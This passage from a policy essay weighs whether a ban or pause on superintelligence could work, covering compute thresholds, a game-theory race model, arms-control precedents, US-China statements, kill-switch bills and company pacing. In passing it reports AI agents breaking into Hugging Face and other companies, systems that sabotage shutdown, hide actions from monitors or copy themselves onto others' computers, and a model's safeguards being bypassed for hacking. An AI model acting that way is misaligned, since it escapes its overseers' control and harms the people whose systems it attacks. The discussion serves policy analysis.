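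Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's thresholds, as they would Aguirre's caps. According to one estimate collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. By a more recent measurement, based on the cost of reaching a fixed score with openly released models, better algorithms account for a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate in Barnett's range, a factor of 60 a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

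| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What 10^24 operations would achieve after three years, in today's operations | Time until one chip could do in a year what takes 10^25 operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 2 × 10^29 | 17 months |

Even at the lowest of these rates, governments would have to cut their thresholds by two-thirds every year to keep the same models illegal. The limit of 16 chips would fall to five after a year and to fewer than two after another, so inspectors would soon be looking for single computers.

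A ban would itself slow this progress, though, perhaps a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the measured gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, both of which bring larger gains in larger training runs. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore result from growing computation, and a cap on computation would slow it. Ho points out that the evidence is not strong, because the researchers ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. Ho also thinks that much of the progress came from better data. Some of that data consists of answers from existing models, which developers use to train smaller ones, and the existing models would still be available under a cap on new training runs.

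The treaty's restrictions on research would slow progress further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models of 2024 with less than eight H100s' worth of computing power, an amount whose use no known method could reliably detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would struggle to find out which of their ideas worked at scale. Scher informally guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, mainly because most people obey the law and investors avoid crimes. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold yearly fall would become a fall of about a tenth, and a fixed threshold might last for decades. The guess assumes that people do the research,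 and the threat of prison would not deter an AI system that could do it on a few hidden chips.

Barnett considers the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The numbers that make up the best openly released models take about a terabyte of storage, which fits on a portable drive, so nobody can recall a model once a company has published it. Even if the company kept the model to itself, it could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, and they would have to watch many clusters that the treaty exempts.

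Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one, and leading models may already be close to doing so. The treaty's drafters allowed existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. Fifteen months later, METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor what the strongest models do. That is still feasible while they run only in the data centres of a few companies, but would not be if somebody stole or published one.

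Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return, and concludes that governments should prepare early. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, limit chipmaking equipment to a few countries, and make companies report what their models can do. These steps would not stop any training, so someone who doubts the danger could support them as insurance. The argument gives much less support to an immediate ban, because the same uncertainty would be as good a reason to act in 2020 or 2040 as it is today.

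### Surveillance and the freedom to publish

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are breaking a ban. They include interviews, search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, software that monitors employees' computers, review of papers before publication, and monitoring of what people ask AI systems to do. Scher does not recommend all of them, and notes that scientists have not found lie detectors reliable. But a government that used even half of these methods would know a lot about the people it monitored, and might be tempted to use the same tools against journalists or political opponents.

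Supporters of a ban reply that it would affect few people. The treaty's drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be essential. Scher estimates that the people who matter number in the tens of thousands overall. Hardly any private individuals own 16 H100s. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban need not intrude on the average person's life any more than controls on nuclear weapons do.

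The reply is convincing about chips, since a rule for clusters worth half a million dollars would affect very few people. It is weaker about research. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know enough to try out an idea. A secret project could recruit people the authorities weren't watching, so the authorities would always have a reason to watch more people. Monitoring the use of AI systems would affect far more people, because over a billion now use them. Having software do the monitoring and report only suspected violations would be less intrusive than using human inspectors, but users would have to trust whoever set it up.

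The restrictions on publishing would be a more direct loss of freedom. The treaty would forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, so legal work could become illegal from one day to the next. The change would stand for 30 days without the council's approval. After that, the American and Chinese governments would decide together, so the Chinese government would have a say in what American scientists could publish.

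Governments have restricted technical knowledge before, but the precedents are not all reassuring. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, and whether the law is constitutional remains unsettled. Until 1996 the United States also classed encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, although the same technology now protects online payments. Restrictions on AI research might likewise hold back useful work, because a method that makes general models more efficient to train would often do the same for medical models.

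The treaty's drafters accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom because it might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That comparison should matter to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and expects its owners to control it. It should not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is remote, because for them the treaty means a definite loss of liberty in exchange for protection from something unlikely.

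Yudkowsky and Soares promise an unintrusive ban only if the world stops now. They think serious AI development might be possible on a laptop within ten years if nothing changes. A government could then enforce a ban only by watching laptops. Someone who dislikes surveillance but thinks a ban will eventually be needed therefore has a reason to want it early, while inspectors would still be looking for buildings rather than laptops.

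## Whether rival states would keep to a ban

Inspectors can count chips only in countries that let them in, so a worldwide ban needs the United States and China to want one. Many critics think neither ever will. They may agree that the world would be safer if both stopped, but they expect each country to think it would gain more by continuing while the other stops.

### The race objection

If the United States passed the bill by Sanders and Casar and China passed nothing like it, Chinese companies would carry on after American companies stopped, perhaps hiring researchers the Americans had laid off. If a Chinese company then built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, the Chinese government could use it to break into foreign networks, design weapons, outgrow every other economy and stop anyone else from building another.

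The possibility that a cheating state could gain a permanent advantage makes this objection much stronger than the usual complaint that regulation hurts competitiveness. A country that falls behind in solar panels can catch up later by building better factories. Arms treaties also hold partly because each member can respond to cheating in kind, which would no longer be possible once the cheat's advantage was permanent.

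James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against the Statement on Superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues quote his warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Trump made a similar point the day before his speech to the United Nations in September 2026, in a post that appears in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and each side's preparations give the other a reason to hurry.

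The objection depends on the winner keeping control of what it builds. If superintelligence would probably kill its makers too, a country that stopped would be protecting itself as well as everyone else. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can make precise how much danger it takes to change a government's mind.

### A game between two states

In a model that Roussel and colleagues, including Aguirre, published in May 2026, each of two states chooses either to race or to pause. A state that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1, and the other state scores 1 − W. W is the size of the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the first state to build superintelligence loses control of it, both states score −C, where C measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with the prize.

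A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a pausing state has none. Pausing costs speed, though. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−D/σ))

where D is its lead and σ (sigma) measures how much luck matters. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to the lead. With σ = 0.1, two equal rivals each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time.

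At W = 1, a state that races alone can therefore expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What the two states do | Your payoff if C = 1 | If C = 3 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You race, your rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| You pause, your rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, the gap between losing the race and a catastrophe is as large as the gap between winning and losing. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 0.57 rather than 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 rather than 0.06 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28, though both would have got 0.50 by pausing. The race objection describes this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

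At C = 3, each state does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races, so the outcome depends on trust. At C = 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races. A joint pause becomes stable at about C = 1.6, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does at about C = 8.9.

Most people would say that everyone dying is far more than nine times as bad as becoming the second most powerful country. If governments agreed, and believed the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the model implies that they would already have stopped. They may think the chance is much smaller. Suppose they think extinction is 100 times as bad as losing the race, and the racer's chance of winning is still 82 per cent. A joint pause is then stable if they put the risk above about 0.4 per cent, and pausing alone is the better choice above about 1.7 per cent. A government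 that is still racing must therefore either think the danger is close to nil or not be weighing it in this way.

Changing the other assumptions moves the thresholds a good deal:

| Case | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
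| Luck matters more (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest | At any C | C above 1.4 |
| A laggard with a 12% chance | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

The last two rows describe the same race from each side. A country well ahead is more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway and would rather not risk an accident. The country behind is harder to persuade, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. At C = 3 the leader pauses and the country behind races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

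### What the model assumes

A "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban. If both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, with no risk. That resembles the moratorium in the Statement on Superintelligence, which would end when scientists agreed that the work was safe. Under the permanent ban in the American bill nobody would win, so each state's payoff would be the value it places on the present balance of power. A leader that expected to win 88 per cent of the time would give up much more under that ban than it does by pausing in the model.

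The model also has only two players, who choose once and agree about the size of C. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a joint pause harder. They also note that governments face elections, which could lead them to favour a short-term gain over their country's long-term interest. They treat the race as over when somebody wins, although a loser might build its own system later and lose control of it.

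Roussel and colleagues leave out inspection, which is easy to add. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability q, early enough for its rival to start racing with no lost ground. At C = 1, cheating is then worth 0.57 if it goes undetected and 0.28 if it is caught, while keeping the agreement is worth 0.50. Cheating is the worse choice once q is above about one in four, so even inspectors who miss most cheats could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stable agreement, provided that they catch the others in time. Inspection could also backfire. Roussel and colleagues cite an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which rivals who know too much about each other's progress take more risks.

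Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite the 2023 open letter, with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows that governments worry about AI, but not that they would give up an advantage over a rival because of that worry.

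### Technologies that states have given up

Nuclear weapons are campaigners' favourite precedent. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, writes that people once dismissed nuclear non-proliferation just as they now dismiss a ban on superintelligence, yet no state has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot explain the first 23 of those years, because states first signed it in 1968, and fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint since.

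A better measure is how few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. Lack of interest does not explain this, because few weapons are more useful to a government that fears invasion. Inspectors can check much of what matters, because making the material for a bomb takes large plants, though Iraq hid a programme from them until its defeat in 1991. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection instead.

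The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 keep their weapons. A ban on superintelligence would require more, because the two leading countries in AI would have to stop first. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles in 1972, they set ceilings that satellites could check, and each kept enough missiles to destroy the other.

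The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same rules to all its members, and inspectors watched them destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in 2023. Chemical weapons do little against troops with masks and protective suits, and the countries that gave up the largest stocks had more effective weapons. Syria, whose government was fighting for survival and had fewer alternatives, joined in 2013 and went on using chlorine and sarin. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The next year a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Inspectors are good at checking declared weapons but much worse at finding undeclared ones.

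The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best evidence for the race objection. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Some Soviet scientists apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States lost little by complying, because it had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs were of much military use. A country that kept to a ban on superintelligence while its rival cheated might lose far more.

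Human cloning seems to have stopped almost everywhere without a binding world treaty. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned human cloning, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, so the technique might well work on people, but nobody has shown that a human clone exists. No inspector could watch every fertility clinic. However, countries give up little by not cloning people, because cloned animals often die young, infertile couples have better options, and no government would gain power from a clone. Restraint also fails occasionally. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

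A superintelligence that obeyed its owner would be more useful than anything on this list, so a ban would have to rely on inspection and fear, whereas the ban on cloning relies on states' lack of interest. Inspectors could watch large training runs much as they watch uranium plants, because both need big buildings and rare equipment. Research on better algorithms would be harder to inspect, like research on germs, because a small laboratory can do it and it resembles legitimate work. I therefore expect states would keep to a limit on training better than a limit on research. Fear may also restrain states more than it did with nuclear weapons, but only if the leaders of the United States and China think a superintelligence might turn against the country that owns it, a danger that nuclear weapons do not pose.

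### What Washington and Beijing say

Neither the United States nor China has proposed or endorsed a ban. Before the United Nations met in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that neither the United States nor China signed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the two countries to talk, as the Americans and Soviets had during the Cold War.

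Trump's speech was the firmest American rejection. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead of China, by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". In the model, a comfortable lead makes it safer for a country to pause. Trump treats it as a reason to carry on, which makes sense only if he thinks the danger is small.

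Vice President JD Vance complained on the *All-In* podcast that AI companies build dangerous systems and then ask for "a one-world governance structure". As quoted in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*, he told them to stop of their own accord, to share their defensive tools, and not to come to the government for regulation. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists one line from these remarks, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", among signs of political momentum for a ban, but the fuller quotation points the other way.

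After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more conciliatory the next day, saying that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

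Xi has been more specific about control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That statement could support a treaty against systems that nobody can control, but a government could also use it to justify building a superintelligence and promising to control it.

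China has little reason to trust or accept an American call for restraint that comes with a plan to keep America ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a slower pace but also for strict controls on chip exports to preserve the American lead. The state-backed *Global Times* presented his plan as part of an effort to contain China, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti. Vesti also reports that Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but treats that as separate from the international race, and is unwilling to accept limits from outside.

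The two governments also seem to disagree about W, the size of the winner's advantage. According to a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Americans see a winner-takes-all contest, while Beijing assumes that if the Americans got there first, Chinese companies would soon catch up, as they did with smartphones and electric cars. If he is right, Chinese leaders have less reason to race than American ones, but they may also see less reason to give anything up for a treaty. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expected China to pursue both guardrails and faster work on AI agents, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

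The United States and China have made only modest agreements so far. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, according to the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked to accept it.

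On his return Trump said that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. That is still a change from September. None of these agreements limits what AI either country may train.

### The gap in computing power

American export rules keep the best chips out of China. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip. How far this sets China back depends on how much less computing power its companies have. If, for illustration, China's largest site had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of America's largest, a training run that took a month in America would take about 14 months in China.

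If algorithms keep improving by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, a gap of that size would amount to a lead of between 14 months and two and a half years, which would fit Trump's claim. But the real lead may be shorter, because comparing two sites could exaggerate the gap between two countries. Chinese companies can spread their work over several sites, use smuggled chips, or rent computing power abroad, which the American Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. They can also learn from American models that anyone can use.

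Miotti wants the United States to use its position, and he proposes a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home, deter others from building it, and use the West's control over chips to verify that nobody does. The plan could work while China needs foreign chips and equipment. But Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is developing its own. He thinks the Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", but the West's leverage would shrink as they caught up.

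It is also difficult to use chips both to win the race and to end it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal rivals both pause once C is above 1.6, but a laggard with a 12 per cent chance of winning does not pause until C is above 3.6. Export controls that widen the American lead therefore make China harder to persuade, unless the United States offers to relax them in return for a treaty. Trump could make that offer from a strong position now. So far both governments have treated chip controls as part of the competition, and Bessent insists that the agreement on military AI has nothing to do with it.

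## Measures short of a ban

Neither the United States nor China is close to accepting a ban, but governments and companies can slow AI down or make it safer without one. They can pause large training runs for a few months, limit the pace of improvement, review models before release, require an off switch, or make companies report accidents and pay for the damage. Each has been tried or drafted since 2023.

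### The six-month pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. No laboratory stopped and no government stepped in. Mindplex lists xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that went on developing more capable models. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI less than four months later.

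Mindplex concludes that petitions cannot stop AI. But the letter asked each company to pause voluntarily for six months in the hope that its rivals would too, so it was a poor test of a compulsory pause with penalties, which nobody has yet tried.

### Pacing by the companies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a milder measure, "pacing", which means improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do; that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed; and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group could do. He feared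 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, explaining that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that no company could build some of the safeguards alone (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

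Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them can make such a case. By Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. One competitor that cannot make such a case is enough to cancel the second promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action that the company can change whenever it likes.

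On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

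Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic's October securities filing had already listed a delay of more than a month among its business risks. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

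Even a genuine delay of this kind achieves little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the delayed model starts from better ideas. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low.

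The forecasters expect more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build a better one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The forecasters estimate that if it kept this up throughout the acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

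A waiting period slows the feedback loop by setting a minimum time per round, of the kind Ord described. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year. But Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could weaken it by improving its models in many small steps. The forecasters generously assumed that the rule covered every small improvement.

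OpenAI has proposed a different kind of pacing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on a ceiling, with safeguards in place before each step up. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the ceiling would rise as safety methods improved, and the companies would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model predicts the next fragment of text as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easy to compute, but developers can use trial-and-error training to make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

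OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Two of the leading companies have therefore shown that they can stop for a while, but both kept control over when to start again.

### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework by early August and kept it secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

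The government had meanwhile shown that it could compel a company. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Anthropic's Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that other models on the market could perform the same tasks. Fable 5 returned worldwide after nineteen days, once Anthropic had privately agreed to coordinate with the government on future models.

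By the end of June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for approval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and Conner both call this arrangement licensing in practice, because a company that launches without permission risks losing its product overnight.

This measure is the fastest-acting one tried so far, and also the easiest to abuse. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and the courts. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision was made for safety or because of a quarrel. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to legislate, because a president can undo executive measures as easily as he makes them.

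Amodei has asked for a formal version. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November he added that the government should also be able to block training and use inside a company. This matters because a company could set off an intelligence explosion with a model it never released.

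Lifland supports the power, but expects judgements made under it to be disputed while the science of risk assessment is so weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a law could stop a company from writing risk reports that satisfy the rules but reveal little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for Californian law and another for its own use.

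### An off switch

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so.

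Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill that would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the companies selling access to them earn at least $500 million a year from them. The government could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended, or if unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have a company switch off one ability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order, and officials would check that it had done so.

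Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Over a full year, the higher fine would take about a seventh of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year.

The attack that prompted the bill shows the limits of this approach. OpenAI could always have switched its agents off, but its staff did not understand the early warnings in time. The agents included experimental models, which a rule limited to systems that outsiders pay to use might not cover. A company also cannot switch off copies of itself that a system has made on other people's computers.

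Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks the government is very unlikely to act in time. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. But companies could still exceed the minimum, and the bill would at least require the most careless ones to meet it.

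In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar last resort as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Like the American bill, the amendment would help most against a dangerous system that is not yet clever enough to prevent its own shutdown.

### Liability and incident reporting

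Liability makes a company pay for the harm its systems do, which gives it a reason to be careful without a regulator telling it how. Amodei would hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed a safety law. This is weaker than Aguirre's strict liability, under which even a careful company would pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough on its own. The harm could be more than a company can pay for. The internet takeover Amodei fears, for example, could cost several times the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its record share offering.

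Reporting rules are less demanding, and an incident in 2026 showed why they are needed. Gemini, Google's AI, broke into three companies in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. California's law SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines most such incidents by death, injury or catastrophe, so it would probably miss a break-in that hurt nobody. Reports do not stop anything by themselves, but they let a government know when to use its other powers.

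### Objections to a pause, and the replies

One objection to a pause is that progress would build up and then arrive all at once. Suppose the computation available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and better methods triple what each operation achieves, for a combined twelvefold gain each year. In the extreme case where governments forbid larger runs for two years and everything else continues, developers could then train a model with 144 times as much effective computation as the last one. Without the pause, they would have reached the same point by the same date, but in smaller steps, with time to study each model for warning signs.

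The extreme case is unlikely. Companies buy chips mainly to train and sell better models, so a credible pause would reduce the buying. Researchers also need large runs to learn which ideas work at scale. Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in stages, as OpenAI suggests for its ceiling. The forecast for Anthropic's delay does support part of the objection, because it implies that continuing research makes up nearly all the time lost to a short pause in training. A pause therefore has to cover research as well, which makes it harder to enforce.

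Another objection, in Anthropic's policy, is that if a careful company stops alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company also loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a good argument against pausing alone and for a law that binds every company. Such a law would not bind foreign rivals, but Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which is enough for a short pause. A small delay may also cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of its announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

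Amodei used to object to a pause on the grounds that safety researchers need strong models. He writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them for alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models an almost endless source of insight, and thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Researchers could keep studying those models during a pause, but this could not prepare them for faults that appear only in the next generation, as GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research did. A pause therefore probably helps most at first and less with each year.

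The last worry is that a pause might never end, because whoever lifted it would be blamed for a disaster but not for cures lost by keeping it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and there is still none. Other pauses have ended. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and seven months later a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The American government stopped funding some experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and started again in 2017, once it had rules for reviewing them. In both cases somebody had the task of writing the rules. A fixed end date would protect better against stagnation, but it would let the work resume even if nobody had solved the problem.

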